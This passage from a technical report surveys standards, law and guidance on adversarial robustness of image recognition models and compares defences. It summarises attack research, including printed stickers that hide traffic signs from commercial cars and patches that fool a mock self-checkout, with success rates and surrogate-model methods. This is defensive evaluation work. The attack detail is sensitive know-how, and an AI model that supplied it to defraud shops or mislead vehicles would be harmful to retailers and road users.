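Both rules compare the measured figure directly with the threshold, without allowing for chance. If 280 of 1,000 images fail, the measured rate of 28% is below a limit of 30%, but it could easily have been above with a different sample of images. The true rate probably lies between 25% and 31%. If 2,800 of 10,000 images fail, the range narrows to between 27% and 29%, and the pass is convincing. ISO/IEC's Part 1 handles this better by describing the use of an appropriate statistical test to reach the decision. A developer can combine a threshold with a statistical test by requiring the upper end of the range to be below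 the limit.

### Measures that can miss an attacker

The ISO/IEC draft lists further measures of robustness, and some of them are misleading if an attacker is part of the threat model.

One measure is the probability that a random change will alter the answer. The system passes if this is below a critical probability. The linear classifier from the first section shows why passing does not rule out a successful attack. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01, and a score of 0.22. An attacker who moves every value by 0.0072 in the right direction flips the label. A tester who moves each value by the same amount, up or down at random, flips it only if at least 3,064 of the 3,072 moves go the right way. The chance of that is less than one in 10⁹⁰⁰. The classifier would pass at any critical probability a developer is likely to set, even if the tester estimated the probability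 perfectly. The measure suits random faults, such as sensor noise.

Another measure is the entropy of the model's output, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one class. The draft associates lower entropy with greater robustness. Defensive distillation is a counterexample, since it can bring the entropy close to zero without giving any real protection.

The draft also covers estimates of the smallest input change that alters the network's answer, and measures of how sharply the network's output surface curves. It recommends using these measures only to compare models, so they can't supply a pass mark.

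### Two sentences on adversarial robustness

The ISO/IEC draft's clause specifically on adversarial robustness has two sentences. According to the first, a tester can measure adversarial robustness as the misclassification rate of the input samples under a fixed maximum perturbation. The second lists FGSM, PGD and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis" as examples of methods for creating the perturbation. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal calculations, and the clause doesn't explain how these techniques would produce an adversarial sample.

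The misclassification rate is a good measure. If "the input samples" means all of them, this rate is 100% minus robust accuracy, so a limit on it sets a minimum robust accuracy. Such a limit also avoids the drop rule's bias toward weak models.

The clause is weaker in its examples of attacks. It presents FGSM and PGD as alternatives, although they can give quite different results. With a limit of 50%, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained would pass under FGSM and fail under 20-step PGD at the same perturbation budget. Either attack can also miss the errors of a defence that masks its gradients, as the ICLR 2018 re-test showed.

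Much of what determines the score is absent from the clause:

- the norm and the pixel scale
- the attacker's aim and knowledge of the defence
- the number of steps and restarts, and how to combine the results of several attacks
- repeated runs for a defence that gives random answers
- the treatment of inputs that the model rejects
- adaptive attacks, and who should design them

Other clauses fill some of these gaps. A developer who follows the recommendation to describe the perturbations' type and intensity must state a norm and a budget. The clauses on test data require the developer to document and justify how they produced the data, including any tool or algorithm they used. An assessor could use this to ask for the attack program and its settings. The draft also describes test sets containing pairs of inputs, one normal and one altered, that differ only in the property under test. Saved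 adversarial samples and their originals are such pairs, so the assessor can measure the size of every change.

The draft does not require an attack designed for the defence being tested. A developer could therefore run a single FGSM step against a model that masks its gradients, document everything and report a low misclassification rate. This would satisfy the wording of the adversarial clause but provide almost no evidence of robustness.

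### IEEE 3129 and image recognition services

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a standard specifically for image recognition, IEEE 3129-2023, *Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service*. According to its abstract, it covers test specifications with a set of indicators for common corruptions and adversarial attacks, the threats to robustness, and a framework for assessing a service under various settings. IEEE's board approved it on 15 February 2023, and IEEE published it on 2 June.

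The 34-page IEEE standard also specifies robustness requirements, according to the scope in its GlobalSpec catalogue entry. It is meant for developers, providers and users of such services, and for independent laboratories that score individual implementations.

Common corruptions are faults, such as noise or blur, that occur without an attacker. It makes sense to test for them in the same programme as attacks but score them separately, because accuracy under random noise does not reliably predict accuracy under attack. A buyer who cites IEEE 3129 should ask for separate attack results, with the settings and a pass mark for each.

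IEEE is also working on a recommended practice, P3157, titled *Vulnerability Test for Machine Learning Models for Computer Vision Applications*. It approved the project in March 2022. The planned scope includes criteria for deciding when a test is complete and when to stop, which the adversarial clause of ISO/IEC 24029-3 lacks. Such criteria matter for adaptive attacks because a tester who stops after the first failed attempt has learned very little.

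### Rating attacks by the effort they take

A security laboratory must decide which of thousands of published attacks to try. Laboratories evaluate many security products under ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, and must search public sources for possible vulnerabilities in each product. According to the proposal for ISO/IEC 25959, *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 have "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. An evaluation at a low level of assurance should take only a few months, so nobody can examine every paper.

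Laboratories already narrow such searches using attack potential, a number for how much an attacker needs in order to succeed. Under ISO/IEC 18045, they calculate it by adding up points for five factors, and the proposal would restate these factors in terms that suit deep learning.

| Factor | What it might measure for an image model |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long it takes to develop and carry out the attack |
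| Expertise | Whether the attacker must be able to train models |
| Knowledge of the product | White-box or black-box access |
| Window of opportunity | How many queries the attacker needs, and whether anyone would notice the change |
| Equipment | Computing resources, such as hours on a graphics processor |

The proposal mentions access, queries, computing time and how noticeable the attack is as terms to include, but it does not yet assign them to factors, as the table does, or give them points. With invented values, a patch that a shopper copies from the internet and prints at home might score 1 for time, 2 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 0 for equipment, a total of 4. An attack that needs the model's weights, a specialist and months of computing might score 7, 6, 11, 4 and 4 on the same factors, a total of 32. A laboratory that has to consider attackers of up to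 13 points would test the patch but not the other attack.

The proposal then describes three levels of risk, intended to match the basic, substantial and high assurance levels of the EU Cybersecurity Act.

| Risk | Example product | Attacks to concentrate on | Attacks to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Image recognition for personal use, with no security role | Black-box attacks that need little or no knowledge of the product | Those in which the attacker trains a model to generate samples or patches |
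| Significant | An automatic checkout that recognises drinks and other goods | Physical attacks that have worked in the real world | Purely digital changes to the image |
| High | Object detection for a self-driving car | White-box attacks with full knowledge of the training data, the model and its defence | None specified |

At the checkout, a customer might stick a patch on an expensive item so that the model misses it or classifies it as a cheaper one. The customer can't change the pixels after the camera has captured them. Robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255 is therefore weak evidence that the model resists this attack. A test with printed patches on real goods, at the shop's usual distances and lighting, is much closer to the threat.

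For the car, the laboratory should look for methods that have broken the same defence or a similar one. It should also adapt promising digital attacks so that they still work despite changes in camera angle, position and lighting. This guidance goes well beyond the adversarial clause in ISO/IEC 24029-3 by specifying what the attacker knows and directing the laboratory towards attacks that suit the defence.

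Leaving out digital attacks at the middle level is reasonable for a checkout, but less so for other products with a similar risk. When a service screens uploaded photographs, for example, the uploader controls every pixel. Whether the test includes digital attacks should depend on how the input reaches the model as well as on how much harm an error would do.

The low level also departs from Carlini and colleagues' advice to assume that attackers know how the defence works. This is a defensible way to limit the cost of an evaluation, but passing shows only that a product resists unskilled attackers.

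Ratings will also go out of date. An attack that takes an expert several weeks scores high for time and expertise. The score drops once someone publishes a program that carries out the attack, or a software agent can write one from the paper. The attack may then belong in a basic evaluation. Agents have already broken some published defences this way, so the laboratory should check the date of a rating as well as its value.

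The project is at an early stage. It began on 18 September 2025, according to DIN, the German standards body. In March 2026, the responsible working group called for more attack scenarios by 15 May and an updated draft by 12 June, with comments due on 31 July, according to ISO/IEC's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026). ISO listed a second working draft in June. Working drafts come before the committee draft and the public enquiry. ISO/IEC 24029-3 has already been through its public enquiry.

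The International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) scheduled a talk by the project editor for 1 October 2026. The announcement, ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), says eight national bodies supported the project and that the editors are still developing attack scenarios. A later project might validate the ratings on a model product. Until then, a developer can use the five factors as a checklist for describing the attacker, but there are no agreed points to cite.

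### ITU-T F.748.82 on robustness training

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is preparing a document about training rather than testing, F.748.82, *Framework for the robustness training of visual model based on deep learning* (2026). A draft from June 2025 already had this title. On 22 June 2026, Alibaba and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology submitted minor changes to the document and proposed it for consent.

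The responsible study group consented to F.748.82 at a meeting in Geneva from 6 to 17 July, according to the meeting's ITU executive summary (2026). A text still needs approval after consent. Another text from the same group, ITU's *Technical requirements and evaluation methods of AI-based driver behaviour detection application* (2025), was approved 51 days after consent. F.748.82 may therefore have been approved by now, and a developer who wants to cite it should check its status with ITU.

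ITU restricts the drafts to account holders, so the public description of the scope is little more than the title. The scope is a framework for training robust deep learning models for images, which would fit adversarial training. A developer who adopts the framework will still need a separate test with its own threat model, because following a training procedure doesn't guarantee a robust model. The re-test of thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed this.

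## What law and security guidance ask of the developer

Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of certain AI systems to protect them against adversarial samples, but does not specify how accurate a system must remain under attack. Standards bodies and security agencies have published more detailed documents, most of them advisory, which also largely leave the developer to decide what level of accuracy under attack is acceptable.

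### Which systems Article 15 binds

Article 15 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the 2026 amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the first group as stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second is AI embedded in products that EU product-safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A program that looks for disease in X-rays would therefore normally be high-risk, but an automatic checkout that recognises drinks would not. The Act leaves cars to vehicle legislation, so Article 15 does not apply directly to the object detector in a self-driving car.

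The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A company that buys a finished model and sells it inside its own product can therefore be the provider, even if it cannot retrain the model.

### What the article requires

Article 15 demands "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life, and then treats the three separately.

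- On accuracy, the provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use.
- On robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup systems are one way to achieve this.
- On cybersecurity, the system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider's measures must, where appropriate, prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make the model err.

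Under the Act, adversarial samples are a cybersecurity matter, although researchers call resistance to them robustness. A developer who reads only the Act's robustness rule will find duties that mostly concern accidents.

The article contains no percentage, perturbation budget or list of attacks. For the model in the first section, with 94% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy, the provider would clearly have to declare the 94%. Article 13, on instructions for use, also requires the provider to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which they tested the system, but it does not specify a measure. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests the legislators knew "appropriate" would be hard to check.

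### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The EU postponed these duties, the first of which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July and took effect three days later. The table combines the new dates with the later deadline for public authorities, which comes from the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

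| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI embedded in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2030 |

For other systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, the Act imposes these duties only if their design later changes significantly. Retraining an old model on adversarial samples might count as such a change, so a provider should check the legal consequences first.

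### The unfinished European standards

The EU intends harmonised standards to turn the AI Act's general wording into technical requirements. Following them is voluntary, but *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that systems developed in accordance with such a standard are presumed to conform with the Act. This presumption applies only after the EU's Official Journal has listed the standard, and the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law. A newly published standard may therefore have no legal effect for some time.

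The standards are late. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to make them available by the last quarter of 2026, including setting up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

The draft that matters most for adversarial samples is CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), on the cybersecurity of AI systems, which is meant to support Article 15(5). It went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the scheduled date. The German enquiry ran until 15 July, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. The planned publication date is 12 January 2027, which is later than the target set in October 2025. Even if the drafters meet the January date, providers of stand-alone systems will have less than eleven months to apply the standard before their duties begin, and the Commission's review will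 take up part of that time.

### What the cybersecurity draft contains

Under prEN 18282, the provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The clause on adversarial attacks groups measures under the Act's five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Adversarial training would fit under prevention. The draft defines a control as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time, and sending doubtful images to a human reviewer might qualify.

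The testing clause has headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. These match much of what ISO/IEC 24029-3 omits from its two sentences on adversarial robustness. But the four parts on adversarial testing take up less than two pages, and the clause on acceptance criteria, which applies to every kind of attack, takes up less than one. That leaves little room for figures suited to different products. The draft also has no normative references, so a provider can follow it without applying any other standard, such as ISO/IEC 24029.

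According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. However, one of its guiding principles lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the technical documentation justifies them. This weakens the draft as a common test. The exception is fair to a company that cannot retrain a model it bought, but it could also let a provider replace adversarial training with a simple filter and a one-page explanation. The value of the objective criteria will depend on how strictly assessors judge such explanations.

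CEN and CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A patch covering a tenth of a picture is hardly small, so a provider that faces patch attacks should list them under the draft's broader term, model evasion, which covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

The standards for accuracy and robustness are further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists a combined draft on both subjects that began in September 2025. DIN and its European partners seem to have since split it into separate projects on accuracy and robustness, which began on 4 August 2026. The accuracy part will contain requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is therefore unlikely to set one accuracy figure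 for systems as different as a medical scanner and a recruitment program.

### NIST's three surviving defences

Outside the EU, the most widely cited guidance is probably NIST AI 100-2 E2025, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST describes it as voluntary and without the force of law. It does not specify which attacker a developer should plan for, but it gives each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion in general and NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion. Citing these identifiers in a contract can avoid ambiguity.

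In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of defence that have proved resilient, which are adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. They say that all three trade some accuracy for robustness and require more computation, and that designing a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy remains an open problem.

The test results in the earlier sections support this list, which leaves out detectors and diffusion purifiers. It also leaves out patch masking, although PatchCleanser, a patch-masking defence, has its own proof. A developer facing sticker attacks should therefore not treat the three classes as complete.

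For a company with a bought model, the list is not much help, apart from smoothing with a denoiser.

### ETSI's split between changing a model and surrounding it

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) report *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (TR 104 222, 2024) classes defences that require the developer to change the model as "model enhancement" and the rest as "model-agnostic".

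| | Changes the model | Leaves the model as it is |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI's categories for evasion attacks | Data preprocessing, model hardening, robustness evaluation | Detection of adversarial samples, input restoration, output restoration |
| Defences from earlier sections that would fit | Adversarial training | Detectors, JPEG compression, DiffPure |

A company without access to the weights can use this as a first filter, since it shows which column to look in. However, ETSI writes that when nobody can update a deployed model, only model-enhancement defences are possible. This must be a slip, because by ETSI's own definitions the model-agnostic defences are the ones that remain possible.

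Some defences don't fit neatly into one column. Randomized smoothing changes the model if the developer trains it on noisy pictures, but not if a separate denoiser cleans the pictures first. The split also doesn't indicate whether a defence works, and many of the defences that failed against adaptive attacks are in the right-hand column.

TR 104 222 is a survey, so it sets no requirements. ETSI (2021) published what appears to be the first edition in May 2021, and the reference list of the 2024 version includes no dated work later than that year. Its content therefore predates DiffPure and the re-tests that exposed DiffPure's weakness. ETSI warns that researchers are still studying how defences against different attacks interfere with one another. Defences against the same attack can also interfere, as when DiffPure lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier.

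ETSI EN 304 223 is a European Standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on a British government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. Developers who adopt it must analyse the threats to their system, design it to withstand adversarial attacks and test it before release. The standard is voluntary, and its requirements are general, with no perturbation budget or minimum accuracy. Its status as a European Standard does not give it legal effect under the AI Act, because that effect depends on publication in the Official Journal.

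ISO and IEC are preparing a further guide, ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN and CENELEC took their definition of data poisoning from it. It is titled as guidance, so developers should expect it to contain recommendations. Anyone who wants to cite it should first check ISO's catalogue for a final edition.

### The German study's working steps

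The most practical of these documents is the Federal Office for Information Security's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, written by staff from the agency, the Fraunhofer institutes AISEC and IAIS, and the testing company TÜViT. It is advice, and the version of June 2022 is numbered 0.9. Its recommended procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Apply ordinary IT security practices.
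2. Identify the current stage in the system's life and analyse the risks at that stage.
3. Write threat models, with at least one white-box and one black-box attacker.
4. Choose defences that suit those threat models.
5. Test whether the defences have increased resilience, preferably with more than one measure, and improve them until they reach the required level.
6. Repeat the process after each stage, and whenever the architecture changes or the model is retrained.

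For the risk analysis, the study grades features of a system as low, medium or high risk. Inputs from a fixed local data set are low risk, inputs from a camera are medium risk, and inputs from the internet are high risk. A service that classifies uploaded photographs, allows unlimited queries and returns a probability for every class would be rated high risk for all three features. Limiting the number of queries and returning only the label would lower two of these ratings. But according to the study, one-step attacks and samples prepared on a similar model remain possible even when queries are heavily restricted.

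The study ranks adversarial training first among defences and recommends considering it for every model exposed to outside inputs. It suggests training with PGD or an improved form of FGSM, and with several norms. It treats detectors as a second line of defence and advises against relying on defences that current attacks have broken. It also advises giving general accuracy and adversarial robustness equal importance, which is hard to justify for products where attacks are rare and do little harm, because legitimate users would have lower clean accuracy every day for a small benefit.

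The study proposes two measures for attacks with a fixed perturbation budget. One is the attack success rate, calculated over all altered samples, which gives 24% instead of 25.5% in the first section's example. The other is the smallest number of steps an attack needs to succeed, which depends heavily on the step size. The three-feature classifier from the first section changes its answer when each feature has moved by 0.147, so an attack needs three steps of 0.05 or fifteen steps of 0.01. A developer who reports this measure must therefore also record the step size. A high step count can also mean that the defence has masked its gradients.

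The study recommends complete verification for networks with up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers, approximate bounds for those with up to about 100,000 neurons and ten layers, and randomized smoothing or attack tests for larger networks. By 2026, LipNeXt could certify specially built networks with billions of weights, so these limits are already too low for some designs. The study says to expect such changes.

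The guidance leaves the "required level" of resilience open. Its advice on verification suggests looking for a suitable goal, for example in standards. But under the ISO/IEC draft on statistical tests, the developer sets the threshold, and Article 15 requires only an appropriate level, so a developer who follows these references still has to choose a number.

### Binding duties, advice and the missing pass mark

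| Document | Legal force | Threat model | Defence | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems | Unauthorised third parties; no budget | Appropriate measures, none by name | Accuracy metrics chosen by the provider | None |
| CEN and CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Draft; following it will be voluntary | The provider identifies threats and the attacker's knowledge | Five groups of measures, with alternatives allowed | Adversarial testing | A general clause on acceptance criteria |
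| Vassilev and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary | Classes of attacker to choose from | Three classes judged resilient | None prescribed | None |
| ETSI, TR 104 222 | Advice | Classes of attack | Categories, without a required choice | None prescribed | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard with requirements | The developer analyses the threats | General security principles | Security testing in general | None |
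| Federal Office for Information Security | Advice | At least one white-box and one black-box attacker | Adversarial training first | Success rate, steps needed, smallest successful change | Left to the developer |

Only Article 15 binds anyone directly, and it is among the least specific of these documents. A contract can make the voluntary documents binding on a developer. A buyer who cites one should name the clauses that apply, because the phrase "in accordance with NIST AI 100-2" would oblige the supplier to do almost nothing.

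### Should the rules fix a figure?

The main argument for open wording is that products and attackers vary. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it is "highly contextual", and they describe attacks that a numerical limit, such as a legal requirement of 70% accuracy under pixel changes of 8/255, would not prevent. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else. In a later case, according to US prosecutors, a man in various wigs got the service to verify fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

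Robust accuracy figures also go out of date as attacks improve. If a law had required 60% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2022, DiffPure would have passed, but a better attack showed a year later that its robust accuracy was well below 60%. Open wording such as "appropriate" covers the new attack without an amendment, because a provider can hardly call a defence appropriate once others have shown how to break it.

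On the other hand, open wording lets providers choose the test that makes their product look best. Two providers could sell the same small network, trained by Amini and colleagues, and one could declare 77.7% accuracy, measured at a budget of 2/255, while the other declared 49.1%, measured at 8/255. An auditor would have no agreed basis for rejecting the first figure, and buyers might prefer the provider with the weaker test. A common figure, or at least a common budget, would remove this advantage. Small companies would also know in advance how much protection is enough, instead of finding out when an authority disagrees with them.

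Setting a fixed figure in law is difficult because the figure depends on which attacks are tested. If the law also fixed the list of attacks, providers could pass with defences that stop only those attacks, as the masked defences at ICLR 2018 did. If it required the figure to hold against every known attack, an unchanged product could become unlawful when someone published a new attack. Certified accuracy largely avoids both problems, but the network described earlier, certified for changes of 8/255, is too inaccurate for most buyers, even on clean images.

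A standard that fixes the test procedure is easier to defend than one that fixes a pass mark. It could require every provider to report robust accuracy over all test images, at several stated budgets, under both a common set of attacks and an adaptive attack, and let each product's sector set the pass mark. The two providers in the example would then have to publish the same measures. The standard would need regular revision as attacks improve, which a standards committee can do more easily than a legislature. It would also fit the benchmarks that Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage.

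Without such a procedure, the strongest evidence that a level is appropriate is a record made before the test. It should show which attackers the provider considered, why the chosen budget matches them, and what harm the remaining errors could do.

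## Choosing a defence and writing the requirement

To make that record, a developer has to match a defence to an attacker, check that the product can meet the defence's prerequisites, and decide how far to trust the defence's scores. The table below gives the figures for the defences covered so far and adds patch removal, which is common with object detectors, the models that locate and label every object in a picture. A patch remover searches each picture for a region that looks adversarial and erases or repaints it before the picture reaches the detector.

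Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine patch defences on pictures of people. Under attack, the undefended detectors had a mean average precision of 30.7 out of 100, a score that falls when a detector misses people or reports some who are not there. NutNet, the best defence that removes patches, raised the score to 76.5 and took 71 milliseconds per picture. Adaptive attacks weakened most of the defences. PAD resisted them well but took about 30 seconds per picture.

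| Defence | Attacker covered | Prerequisites | Clean-accuracy cost | Running cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Faint changes within the trained norm and budget | Access to the weights, labelled data, a large network | About 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet | Nothing extra per answer; training takes six to nine times the computing | Attack tests that have held up since 2018 |
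| Randomized smoothing with a denoiser | Changes within a small L2 radius | A diffusion model suited to the pictures | 5.8 to 28.6 points on ImageNet | 100 to 100,000 noisy copies per picture | Statistical guarantee |
| Provably robust networks | Very small changes | A network designed and trained for proofs | Large: 49% to 82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | One pass for Lipschitz networks, far more for branch and bound | Proof |
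| Patch masking (PatchCleanser) | One patch of known maximum size | The model's labels; in practice, training on masked pictures | At most 1 point on ImageNet for patches up to 3% of the picture | 36 to 666 runs of the model per picture | Proof, for labelled test pictures |
| Patch removal | Patches that stand out from their surroundings | For many methods, sample patches to train on | Depends on how often it erases real objects | 44 milliseconds to about 30 seconds per picture | Attack tests; adaptive attacks weaken most methods |
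| Diffusion purifier (DiffPure) | In theory any; in tests, mostly faint changes | A diffusion model suited to the pictures | Roughly 5 to 7 points on CIFAR-10 | About 100 runs of a large network per cleaned copy | Attack tests, since revised from 71% to about 40% |
| JPEG compression and other filters | Attackers unaware of the filter | None | Depends on the strength | Negligible | Broken by adaptive attacks |
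| Detectors of adversarial samples | Attackers unaware of the detector | Somewhere to send rejected inputs | The false-alarm rate | Usually one small extra model | Ten out of ten bypassed in 2017 |

The losses in clean accuracy were measured on different data sets and networks, so small differences between rows mean little. The figure for DiffPure is based on its clean accuracy of 89–91%, compared with 96% for an ordinary network. Even a simple filter can considerably reduce clean accuracy. In HEART's tutorial, which uses only 12 images, JPEG compression reduced the number of clean images the model got right from nine to seven.

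A developer can choose from the table as follows:

1. Write down how an input reaches the model and what an attacker can change on the way.
2. Rule out every defence that does not cover such a change.
3. Rule out those whose prerequisites the product cannot meet, including the time allowed for an answer.
4. Of the rest, prefer a defence with a proof to one with only attack tests, and tests by outsiders to tests by the defence's designers.
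5. Measure the remaining candidates on the product's own pictures, against pass marks fixed beforehand.
6. If none of them passes, add protection outside the model and leave the pass marks alone.

A developer who starts by comparing the defences' scores would probably pick adversarial training, which has the best record, but might then be protecting the product against a kind of attacker who will never target it.

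### Printed attacks on commercial cars

At a shop checkout where a camera recognises goods, customers could attack the system by putting printed patterns on what they buy. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, cite studies that rank printed patches and stickers among the most widely used physical attacks. It is less clear whether they work on finished products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, but most later attacks were tested on academic models.

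The best evidence on commercial products concerns cars that read traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from the car. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the attacks' designers.

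The team borrowed or rented four cars from best-selling US brands. One recognised stop signs, two recognised speed-limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. The cars' models were secret, so the team prepared each attack on two public models. They tested all 30 combinations of function, attack and public model three times each, in sunlight on the roof of a car park, at 5 miles per hour. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

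Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported against unfamiliar models. The attack whose designers had reported fooling a commercial car failed on all four cars.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason in the way the cars use their detections. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign on reaching the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work during the whole approach, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack succeeds with probability f in each, independently, then

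hiding succeeds with probability fᵐ, and a fake sign with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

When f = 0.8 and m = 5, the sign stays hidden 33% of the time, and a fake sign registers more than 99.9% of the time. The usual academic measure, which averages over all distances, would give 80% for both.

The team then tested the three attacks outdoors against the academic models they were designed for, with full knowledge of the models, and scored the results both ways.

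| Attack | Original paper, unfamiliar models | The four cars | Known model, average over distances | Known model, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Stored detections cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled did store them. The cars' models may also differ more from public models than academic models differ from one another.

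Three runs per combination is also a small number. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in sixteen. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate includes all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

The low average is little reassurance for the checkout, because a shop chain installs the same product everywhere. If that product is the vulnerable one, a single sticker design may work in every branch. The study is more useful as a guide to scoring. The tester should record what the customer is charged, because the label on a single video frame may not determine the charge.

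### Printed patches in a mock shop

Researchers have attacked automatic checkouts since at least 2020 (*Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*). In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025), Na, Lee and colleagues built a mock shop with a shelf, a webcam, real snacks and model fruit. They trained an object detector on 21 snacks and 10 fruits, designed patches with full access to the detector, printed them and filmed 150 consecutive frames per test.

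Patches that hide an item worked in 69.1% of frames for snacks and 77.6% for fruit. Patches that make the detector report an absent item worked in 24.0% and 44.6%. Patches that make it report one product as another chosen product worked much less often, at 10.1% and 10.2%. These are averages, and success varied widely between products. This matters because a thief can choose an easy target, and in digital tests the easiest one worked 52.6% of the time for snacks and 59.3% for fruit.

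Attackers without access to the model did worse but still had some success. In digital tests on snacks, patches prepared on a different detector hid about 50% of the items. The figure rose to 72% when Na and colleagues trained a copy of the detector on its outputs and prepared the patches on that copy. Customers can see such outputs at any checkout that displays what it has recognised. A patch of random noise hid 34% of the items by covering part of each one, so a tester needs printed random-noise patches as a control.

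### The attacker in the requirement

Suppose that the checkout identifies one item at a time on a tray 30 centimetres square, with a camera 60 centimetres above it, and that the shop sells 1,000 products. Because each picture contains one item, the system builder can use a classifier, with an extra class for an empty tray, and PatchCleanser becomes an option. The threat model could read:

- **Aim:** to pay less, by making the model report an empty tray or a cheaper product. The test counts every wrong answer as an error, whichever way the price moves.
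- **Knowledge:** the attacker has a copy of the model, knows the defence, can watch the screen and can try again.
- **Permitted change:** one flat printed sticker of up to 5 by 5 centimetres, with any pattern, anywhere on the item and at any angle.
- **Not covered by the model:** several stickers, larger prints, wrapped or stacked goods, and digital changes, since customers cannot reach the camera's connection.

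*ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, the attack-potential proposal posted by the British standards body BSI, does not require white-box access when the product is a checkout. The requirement here does, because a customer could train a copy of the model on the checkout's outputs.

The defence takes the sticker's size in pixels. If the classifier receives the tray as a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, one centimetre covers about 7.5 pixels and the 5-centimetre sticker about 37. PatchCleanser's masks are upright squares, so covering a sticker turned by 45 degrees takes a mask 7.1 centimetres wide. A sticker on top of an item 15 centimetres tall is 45 centimetres from the camera instead of 60, so it appears a third wider. The budget is therefore a square of about 71 by 71 pixels, which is 10% of the picture. If the developer budgeted for only 37 by 37 pixels,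 less than 3% of the picture, the masks would be too small to cover some stickers.

### Eliminating seven defences

The threat model rules out most of the defences in the table. Adversarial training as usually practised, smoothing and provably robust networks all assume either that each pixel changes only slightly or that the whole change is small. A sticker can violate these assumptions by turning white pixels black. Developers can also train on patches, but Na and colleagues describe such training as under-researched and weak against unfamiliar patches. The evidence for DiffPure comes mainly from faint changes, and the method is too slow for a queue of customers. Filters and detectors fail because the attacker knows about them.

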